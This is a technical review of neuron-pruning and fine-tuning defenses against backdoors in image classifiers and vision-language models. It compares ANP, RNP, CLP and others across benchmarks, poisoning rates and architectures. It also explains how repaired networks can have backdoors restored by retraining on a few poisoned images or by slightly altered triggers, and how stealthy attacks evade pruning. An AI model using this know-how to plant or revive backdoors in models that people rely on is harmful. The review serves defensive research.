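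ANP failed almost completely on all-to-all BadNets in tests by Zheng and colleagues but worked fairly well in tests by Li and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues got a higher ASR on Blend and Trojan, while Li and colleagues got a higher one on the clean-label attack and probably on WaNet. This mixed pattern suggests that the difference isn't simply due to one team running ANP badly, since that should have made its results worse on every attack.

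### Why the results for ANP disagree

The definition of ASR cannot explain the gaps, because all three teams appear to leave out images of the target class.

Tuning is a better explanation, at least for the clean-label attack. Wu and Wang used a mask threshold of 0.2 for every attack. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the threshold to get ANP's best performance, and Li and colleagues pruned until ACC had dropped by about two points. This tuning should have favoured ANP, but limiting the loss of ACC can stop the pruning too early. In both papers that tuned ANP, it lowered ACC by two points on the clean-label attack and left part of the backdoor in place. Pruning a few more neurons at that stage can make a large difference. With RNP on a BadNets network, removing 41 neurons instead of 23 cut ASR from 81% to 0.2%.

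Early stopping does not explain the all-to-all result, because ANP lowered ACC by similar amounts in both tests, 4.3 points in the one by Zheng and colleagues and 4.1 points in the one by Li and colleagues. The attacks, as described, were also nearly the same. Both used a small patch and a 10% poisoning rate, and both mapped each class to the next. ANP must have identified the backdoor neurons in one network and mostly missed them in the other.

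Zheng and colleagues trained their backdoored networks for 150 passes over about 95% of the training images and lowered the learning rate gradually. Li and colleagues trained theirs for 200 passes and cut the learning rate tenfold after the 60th and 120th passes.

Training details can decide whether pruning works. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) tested fine-pruning on backdoors planted with different learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights and optimizers. In the original fine-pruning paper, pruning had cut ASR from 99% to 0% for a sunglasses trigger. Veldanda and Garg trained a network with the same trigger, and fine-pruning left ASR at 95.97% because clean images also activated the backdoor neurons. Of their nine backdoored networks, only one had ASR below 20% for every trigger after fine-pruning.

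ANP has a related weakness, even though it doesn't rank neurons by activation. Its clean loss penalizes pruning any backdoor neuron that also helps classify clean inputs.

The name "clean-label" also covers attacks of different strength. Li and colleagues poisoned 8% of the training set, or 4,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class. Zheng and colleagues give a default poisoning rate of 10%. If this is a share of the whole training set, every image in the target class would carry the trigger, so they may have meant 10% of that class.

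Results also vary by chance between runs. Wu and Wang averaged five runs, while the other two papers give single figures without a spread. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested a range of defenses against BadNets on CIFAR-100, running each test ten times. ACC was stable for most defenses, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. ANP was not among those defenses, but its ASR on Blend varied widely in Wu and Wang's runs with 50 images.

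A gap of five or ten points between methods from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. Comparing methods on the same backdoored network is more informative, but the all-to-all result suggests that one network per attack may not be enough.

### What BackdoorBench found

BackdoorBench removes some of these differences by running many defenses on the same networks. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%. They report 11,492 attack-defense pairs, about three quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations. Some may be missing because ANP, EP and BNP need BatchNorm layers, which two of the architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, don't have.

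To compare the repairs, Wu and colleagues combine the drop in ASR and the drop in ACC into a defense effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}.$$

A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. The formula weights a point of ACC the same as a point of ASR, so a repair that badly damages accuracy can still score well. For example, a repair that cuts ASR from 100% to 0% and ACC from 93% to 43% scores 0.75.

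By this measure, most defenses did well against BadNets and poorly against Blend on all four datasets. The poor results on Blend are surprising because ANP reduced it to about 5% or less in every paper in the table above. The pattern the attacker blends in may matter, since RNP almost completely removed the random-noise version but failed on the cartoon picture that Lin and colleagues used.

Most defenses also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets of smaller or simpler images. Even when a repair stopped the model from assigning triggered images to the target class, the model often still misclassified them. This problem grew with the number of classes, from 10 in CIFAR-10 to 43 in GTSRB, 100 in CIFAR-100 and 200 in Tiny ImageNet.

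The effect of the poisoning rate depended on the method. These results are for CIFAR-10 and a PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of the ResNet-18:

- After CLP, ASR rose with the poisoning rate in most cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that a higher rate involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to prune most of them and keep ACC.
- After fine-pruning, ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Plain fine-tuning showed the same pattern.
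- ANP worked relatively well at all five rates, except on a few attacks. Against SIG, it pruned 328 neurons at a 5% rate and 466 at 10%, and only at 10% did the repair separate the triggered images from one another inside the network.
- EP and BNP gave very different results from attack to attack. Both look for two separate groups in a neuron's values, and how far apart the groups lie changes with the trigger and the rate.

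The explanation for CLP is consistent with its built-in limit, since at $u=3$ it always removes less than 10% of a layer. But ASR also rose with the poisoning rate in unrepaired networks, because some attacks barely work when the attacker poisons one image in a thousand. The trend alone therefore doesn't show that CLP gets worse as the rate rises.

Wu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on the clean-label attack, of why a higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, which left little error for fine-tuning to correct by changing the weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons' activity much more.

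BackdoorBench's software includes RNP as well, but Wu and colleagues do not discuss its results in their analysis.

### Backdoors planted with very few images

An attacker who poisons fewer images is more likely to go unnoticed, and the attack may be almost as effective. Li and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks at four poisoning rates, and at every rate the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Each entry gives ASR, then ACC, in percent.

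| Training images poisoned | No repair | ANP | RNP | RNP, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 100.00 / 93.40 | 0.53 / 91.61 | 0.20 / 92.22 | 3.78 / 92.64 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 100.00 / 92.59 | 1.63 / 78.83 | 0.32 / 90.26 | 2.51 / 90.18 |
| 500 (1%) | 99.96 / 92.67 | 75.80 / 59.42 | 5.29 / 84.80 | 4.45 / 86.59 |
| 250 (0.5%) | 99.18 / 92.36 | 0.00 / 14.42 | 0.00 / 56.32 | 0.46 / 77.29 |

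Li and colleagues label the last row 0.05%, but 250 images out of 50,000 is 0.5%.

At 1%, ANP cut the network's ACC by a third, and the backdoor still worked three times out of four. RNP did much better but lost almost eight points of ACC. At 0.5%, both methods reached an ASR of zero by severely damaging the network. ANP left it barely better than random guessing, and even RNP with fine-tuning lost 15 points of ACC.

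Li and colleagues conjecture that a low poisoning rate makes backdoor neurons harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. This is plausible, because a network trained on few poisoned images may build its trigger detector largely out of features it already has. Pruning the detector would then remove those features too.

The numbers for ANP probably understate its performance, though. Wu and Wang also poisoned 5% of the images in their BadNets test and kept an ACC of 90.20%, compared with 78.83% here. BackdoorBench found ANP fairly reliable at poisoning rates down to 0.1%. More clean data could explain part of BackdoorBench's result, since it gave the fine-tuning defenses 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images.

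CLP came through its own low-rate tests with far less damage. Zheng and colleagues varied the rate for five attacks and kept $u$ at 3. The labels in their table appear to be reversed. The row marked 1% repeats most of the figures from their main experiment, which used 10%. Their text gives an ASR of about 10% for the clean-label attack at a 1% rate, but that figure stands in the row marked 10%. Blend was also weakest before repair in the row marked 10%, at 83.63%, where it should have been strongest. With the labels exchanged, ASR and ACC after CLP were:

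| Poisoning rate | BadNets | BadNets, all-to-all | Trojan | Clean-label | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 / 93.46 | 1.06 / 93.69 | 0.92 / 93.54 | 2.84 / 91.89 | 1.90 / 94.07 |
| 5% | 6.42 / 92.33 | 0.76 / 93.93 | 5.56 / 93.84 | 5.96 / 90.71 | 2.34 / 93.37 |
| 1% | 2.76 / 94.21 | 0.74 / 94.03 | 3.32 / 93.17 | 10.04 / 93.67 | 0.83 / 93.23 |

Only the clean-label attack became steadily harder to remove as the rate fell. On BadNets at 1%, CLP reduced ASR to 2.76% and kept ACC above 94%, a much better result than either ANP or RNP achieved in the other paper. CLP may have an advantage because it doesn't have to expose the backdoor using a few hundred clean images. It needs only a few channels with unusually large weights, which a network may still develop when it learns a trigger from 500 examples. But these results come from different networks in different laboratories, and testing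 all three methods on the same low-rate backdoors would give a more reliable comparison.

### Other architectures

Li and colleagues also ran ANP and RNP on four convolutional architectures, again with 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results averaged over the BadNets, Trojan and Blend attacks.

| Network | ASR after ANP (%) | ACC lost by ANP (points) | ASR after RNP (%) | ACC lost by RNP (points) |
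|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| VGG-19 | 2.95 | 0.31 | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3.25 | 3.53 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.36 | 48.06 | 2.78 | 10.39 |

ANP and RNP perform similarly on a VGG-19, which suggests that ANP's failure on the small VGG in Chai and Chen's tests was due more to the network's size than to its type. Both performed poorly on EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, where defending against BadNets lowered ACC from 76.74% to 34.31% with ANP and to 65.62% with RNP.

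Li and colleagues blame the lightweight design, which leaves few neurons to choose from. But MobileNet-V2 is also lightweight, and it survived both methods. The EfficientNet was about 16 points less accurate than the other networks to begin with, so it may have tolerated little pruning. With ANP, a smaller perturbation budget might also have saved some of the EfficientNet's accuracy. Li and colleagues used the suggested value of 0.4, whereas Wu and Wang had to halve the budget to make training converge on MobileNet-V2.

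CLP has no budget to set, but its cut-off, $u$, depends on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues tested CLP against BadNets on ResNets, VGGs and SENets of several depths and recommend a $u$ of 3 to 4 for general use, but the best value for a VGG-16 was about 9. By the limit derived earlier, $u=9$ lets CLP remove fewer than one in 82 of a layer's channels. It therefore cannot prune any channels in the first two layers of a VGG-16, which have 64 each, even though both Wu and Wang, and Chai and Chen, found the neurons for simple triggers in early layers.

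A backdoor can also take a different form in a different architecture. Wu and colleagues fed networks sets of images, half of them clean and half triggered, and found the images that activated each neuron most. They computed the share of these that were triggered and recorded the highest share in each layer. In a PreAct-ResNet18 and a ConvNeXt, this measure was consistent across attacks. In a VGG-19 it varied a lot, and for some attacks it stayed low even in the last layers. Those attacks also tended to succeed less often. Wu and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts between layers, which a VGG lacks, amplify the backdoor as it passes through the network. If so, backdoor neurons are unusually conspicuous in the ResNets on which pruning methods have been developed.

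### Larger datasets and transformers

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses of all kinds, nearly all of them from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% tested their defense on MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (They write in their conclusion that 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this cannot be right if, as they also report, most papers used three datasets.) ResNets were the most common networks, and BadNets and Blend the most common attacks. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defense.

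The main experiments on ANP, RNP and CLP fit this pattern closely, and even small changes of dataset cause problems. In the tests by Li and colleagues, ANP repaired the SIG network well on CIFAR-10 but badly damaged the one on ImageNet-12. On the GTSRB traffic signs, ANP also brought ASR to zero but cut ACC from 96.33% to 22.89%, while RNP kept ACC at 94.91% with an ASR of 5.74%.

According to Abad and colleagues, most researchers find a defense's settings by experiment and give no clear rule for choosing them when the attack is unknown. Abad and colleagues therefore ran 15 defenses with their published default settings, in about 2,800 successful experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They concede that using the defaults may underestimate some methods. The 15 did not include ANP, AWM, RNP or CLP, but they did include I-BAU and NAD, which have been compared with those methods on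 CIFAR-10.

Both I-BAU and NAD severely damaged accuracy on ImageNet-1K, whatever the architecture. The only defense that worked at that scale was Metasift, which acts before training and so can't help someone who has downloaded a trained model. On CIFAR-100 networks with no backdoor, I-BAU left an average ACC of 39.6% and NAD left 68.3%. A defender who repairs every suspect model would therefore lose accuracy even on the clean ones, and most papers do not report this loss. *TARE* found that ANP also reduces accuracy on clean models, but by less.

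Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, were also harder to repair. On MNIST, many defenses that preserved the accuracy of convolutional networks sharply reduced the accuracy of a ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, the ViT-B/16 was the hardest of the four architectures for many defenses to repair.

BAN, the detector most similar to ANP in these tests, perturbs neurons and looks for errors that fall into one class. BAN and two trigger-reconstruction detectors recognised successful BadNets attacks on several architectures but missed successful versions of Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack. The detectors also did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks, as expected if their designers had tuned them on ResNets.

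Attention layers have no direct counterpart to a convolutional channel, so a defender must decide what counts as a neuron before masking a transformer. *Expose Before You Defend* applied masks to the normalization layers of the language model BERT, with only partial success.

An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with its own class scores, instead of one class for the whole picture. An attacker can make it misclassify the object that carries the trigger or fail to detect that object. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs against both attacks on two convolutional detectors, FCOS and YOLOv5, and on a transformer, DINO. The defender had 500 clean images for Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 100 for MTSD, a set of street scenes with traffic signs.

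Dunnett and colleagues compared their method with pruning alone, fine-pruning and two kinds of fine-tuning. The best of these four still had a median ASR of 94.5% on Pascal VOC and 65.3% on MTSD, so neither form of pruning came close to removing the backdoors. Their method fine-tunes the detector on objects altered to make it misclassify or miss them. It reduced median ASR to 16.3% on Pascal VOC and 3.7% on MTSD, and detection quality on clean images fell by at most about a tenth.

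The comparison does not include ANP or its successors, which choose neurons more carefully than fine-pruning does. Dunnett and colleagues see two obstacles to transferring such methods. Many of them, including AWM, search for a change to the image that causes a wrong class, but an attack that makes objects disappear does not produce one. Most pruning methods are also designed for the channels of a convolutional classifier, and Dunnett and colleagues consider how to prune attention effectively an open question.

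## Whether pruning removes the backdoor or only silences it

A low ASR means that the attacker's original trigger no longer works on the repaired network, but it doesn't measure how close the trigger comes to working. Suppose a backdoored network gives a frog with a checkerboard patch a score of 5 for "frog" and 9 for "plane", the target class. If pruning lowers the "plane" score to 4.5, the network classifies the image as a frog and the attack fails, just as it would on a clean network with a "plane" score of 0.5. But in the pruned network, a slightly different trigger or a small change to the weights could bring the backdoor back.

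### Retraining repaired networks on a few triggered images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired networks keep traces of their backdoor by trying to teach it to them again. They trained each repaired CIFAR-10 network for five more passes on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. That is too few to teach a clean network the backdoor, so a repaired network that learns it has probably kept some trace of it.

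They tested ANP and four fine-tuning methods: I-BAU, FT-SAM (which targets neurons with unusually large weights), FST (which pushes the network's features away from those of the backdoored network) and BTI-DBF (which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it). They did not test RNP, CLP or AWM. For comparison, they also retrained a network that never had a backdoor and one repaired by "exact purification", or fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels. A defender would need to know the trigger to do this.

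The table gives ASR in percent for a ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate.

| Network | Average before retraining | BadNets, after | Blend, after | SSBA, after | Clean-label, after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
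| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 92.1 |

All five practical repairs looked excellent at first but failed after retraining. ANP did slightly better than the fine-tuning methods here, but not on a ResNet-50, where its average ASR after retraining was 83.8%, compared with 57.3% for FT-SAM and 58.3% for I-BAU. Min and colleagues also helped ANP by trying a range of pruning thresholds and keeping the one with the best combination of ASR and ACC.

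In one case, retraining did not restore the backdoor after ANP. Against Blend at a 1% poisoning rate, ANP's ASR after retraining was 0.8%, while the ASR for I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF rose above 95%. At the same poisoning rate, however, ANP's ASR rose back to 87.1% on BadNets and 48.2% on SSBA.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the test on ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU, which fine-tunes on adversarial examples. ASR rose above 80% in most cases but again stayed low in clean networks. They define complete removal as a repaired network giving the same outputs as a clean one on both clean and triggered images. This definition seems too weak for their purpose, since a network whose backdoor is only silenced could meet it and still relearn the backdoor from a handful of images.

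The clean network is a better control than exact purification. Exact purification trains the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present. The purified network may therefore resist retraining because it has learned to ignore the trigger, even if parts of the old backdoor remain.

Retraining requires access to the weights or to the data used for later training. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors on CIFAR-10 by making small changes to triggered images, without changing the repaired networks. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 points across the five repairs, and the same changes rarely worked on clean networks.

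### How far a repair moves the network

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair moves the network away from its backdoored state. With $W_0$ for the backdoored weights and $W_1$ for the repaired ones, they measured ASR on the blended network

$$(1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1. With the practical repairs, ASR tended to pass 20% once $t$ fell below 0.5, about halfway back to the backdoored network. After exact purification it was still at most 2% there, and the backdoor stayed weak until the blend was more than 80% backdoored network.

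Along this path, the weights of a neuron that ANP keeps don't change, because they are the same in both networks. A pruned neuron has weights of zero in $W_1$, so its weights in the blend are $(1-t)\,\mathbf{w}_k$. Moving halfway back therefore restores every pruned neuron's weights to half their original values and changes nothing else. The later layers, which learned to raise the target class's score when those neurons fire, remain intact throughout.

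Retraining may also restore the backdoor even more directly, though Min and colleagues don't test this. In a network with BatchNorm, ANP switches off a channel by setting its scale $\gamma$ to zero, which leaves the filter that detects the trigger in place. If retraining can change $\gamma$, a few gradient steps may reconnect that filter to the later layers. This would not work for a channel with a negative shift $\beta$ and a ReLU directly after it, because such a channel receives no gradient. A defender could prevent this reconnection by deleting pruned channels from the network, but any backdoor neurons that ANP missed could still help the network relearn the backdoor.

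### A repair that resists retraining

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, path-aware minimization (PAM), is a form of fine-tuning. It uses clean images together with images that carry a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels, and solves

$$\min_{W}\ L\!\left(f\Big(x;\ W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2}\Big),\,y\right).$$

At each step, PAM moves the current weights a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the current weights. The repaired network therefore has to classify the images correctly even after part of the repair is undone.

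On the ResNet-18 from the table, PAM reduced average ASR to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. ACC fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. PAM also worked on CIFAR-100, where ASR after retraining was 1.0%. It was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR after retraining averaged 7.5% and was 14.3% on SSBA, and ACC fell by almost five points. Min and colleagues write that average ASR stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their figures for Tiny ImageNet contradict this.

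The step back towards the backdoored network seems to be essential. When Min and colleagues combined the reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM instead, retraining brought ASR back to between 92% and 100%. Larger steps worked better against Blend but reduced accuracy. ASR after retraining was 33.3% with $\rho=0.1$, 2.7% with $\rho=0.5$ and 0.3% with $\rho=0.9$, while ACC after the repair fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can choose $\rho$ by taking a large value that keeps ACC above some minimum.

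These results support the explanation better than the blending experiment does, because PAM changes the distance deliberately and the backdoor then becomes harder to relearn. But PAM needs a reasonable reconstruction of the trigger, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that BTI-DBF cannot produce one for attacks whose features overlap heavily with those of clean images. None of these experiments applied the same idea to pruning.

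### Traces of the backdoor inside repaired networks

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured persistence by looking at neurons instead of predictions. They used TAC to find the neurons in each layer that respond most to the trigger. They then compared the activity of those neurons on triggered images between networks, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 for identical activity. With $S_D$ for the similarity of the repaired network to the backdoored one, and $S_C$ for the similarity of a clean network to it, the backdoor existence coefficient is

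$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_D^{(l)}-S_C^{(l)}}{1-S_C^{(l)}},$$

averaged over $N$ layers. The backdoored network scores 1 and the clean network scores 0. If the similarity in some layer is 0.8 for the repaired network and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer contributes $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71.

The coefficient stayed high in repaired networks even when ASR was close to zero. It was lowest after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and especially high after FST. The other two repairs were NAD and Neural Cleanse, so none of the six was a pruning method. Pruned networks might score differently, because a pruned channel gives the same output for every image and no longer resembles the original channel.

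High similarity doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, though. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, whereas the clean network was trained separately, so the repaired one should look more like the backdoored one whether or not the backdoor was removed. A fairer baseline, if one could be built, would be a network that shares most of its weights with the backdoored one but certainly has no backdoor. Still, the coefficient seems to measure something relevant, because for most attacks it correlated strongly with how easily a slightly altered trigger could reactivate the backdoor.

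The reactivation results are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they first appear. With full knowledge of the repaired CIFAR-10 networks, Zhu, Liang and Wu raised average ASR to between 85% and 98%, depending on the repair. But changes of the same size also worked 85.0% of the time on clean ResNet-18 networks, compared with 93.9% on repaired ones, so most of that success doesn't depend on a backdoor. The gap was much wider on Tiny ImageNet, at 39.8% for clean networks and 71.0% for repaired ones, which is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained.

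ANP and CLP do appear in a similar study of vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes from backdoored and clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions of change in the two models were within 30° of each other, but one in the backdoored model was more than 70° away from any in the clean one. Removing that direction reduced ASR to zero.

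They then measured how much of the weight change along such directions survived each repair. With $\Delta W$ and $\Delta W'$ for the change before and after the repair, and $D$ for the directions, the share that survives is

$$r=\frac{\sum_l \lVert(\Delta W'^{(l)})^\top D^{(l)}\rVert_F^2}{\sum_l \lVert(\Delta W^{(l)})^\top D^{(l)}\rVert_F^2}.$$

It was at least 0.93 after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP and CLP. Yet some of these repairs had worked as judged by ASR, the usual measure. On image captions, for example, CLP reduced one attack's ASR from 81.6% to 1.0%. This fits the idea that pruning can block a backdoor while leaving most of it in the weights. But when Yang and colleagues kept only these directions and discarded the rest of the weight change, the ASR was low, so what survives is not a complete backdoor.

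### Attackers who anticipate the defense

ANP and RNP work only if backdoor neurons react unusually strongly to changes in the weights, and CLP works only if some channels have unusually large weights. No known result guarantees that every backdoored network has such neurons or channels. The theorem for simple text classifiers applies to networks that fit their data in the ordinary way, but an attacker who supplies the finished model can train it differently. Liu and colleagues recognised this kind of problem in 2018, when they described a "pruning-aware" attacker alongside the first pruning defense.

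In the harder of Li and colleagues' two tests with attackers who prepare for RNP, the backdoor worked on 73.36% of triggered images before any repair. ANP lowered this ASR to 54.01%, a reduction of about a quarter, and RNP lowered it to 18.09%, a reduction of about three quarters. Hiding the backdoor also seems to have weakened the attack and lowered the network's ACC, which was 88.56% before repair. Most of the ordinary attacks in the same paper worked on nearly every triggered image and left ACC above 93%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks could defeat RNP.

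*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors designed to be inconspicuous in the weights and found that ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed between 84% and 95% after ANP, CLP or RNP. A backdoor can therefore work without the sensitivity that these methods rely on, even though planting one commonly produces it.

### Do the defenses still work against everyone else?

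A defender can reply that a repair is still worth having if it stops the many attackers who have never heard of ANP. The same experiments by Xu, Liu and colleagues are a good test of this because they include twelve other attacks, most of them designed to hide the trigger or its effect on the network's features. On CIFAR-10, ANP brought ASR below 10% for eight of these attacks, CLP for nine and RNP for six. At least one of the three methods did so for every attack except Narcissus, where the lowest ASR was 49.2%, achieved by ANP.

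The reply is therefore largely right about the three methods together, but less so about any one of them. On Adaptive-Blend, CLP left ASR at 99.6%, while RNP reduced it to 1.6%. On Blend, RNP left ASR at 58.0%, while ANP and CLP both almost eliminated it. A defender who can't measure ASR doesn't know which method has worked. Applying all three in turn might help, but Xu, Liu and colleagues tested them separately, and the accuracy losses could add up.

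The reply is weaker for larger images and newer models. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, CLP reduced ASR below 10% for only one of eight ordinary attacks. On the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, ANP and CLP left ASR above 93% for all six attacks that Yang and colleagues tried, both when the model captioned images and when it answered questions about them. Yang and colleagues had to adapt ANP and CLP to a kind of model the methods were not designed for, and were promoting a competing repair, so better adaptations may exist. On LLaVA-1.5, a similar model, ANP reduced ASR below 10% in three of twelve tests and CLP did so in four.

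An attacker can also benefit from what pruning leaves behind without having anticipated the pruning. The backdoors that Min and colleagues revived after ANP came from standard attacks. If a user repairs a downloaded model and later fine-tunes it on data from an untrusted source, a few poisoned images could restore the backdoor, even though the same images would have little effect on a clean network.
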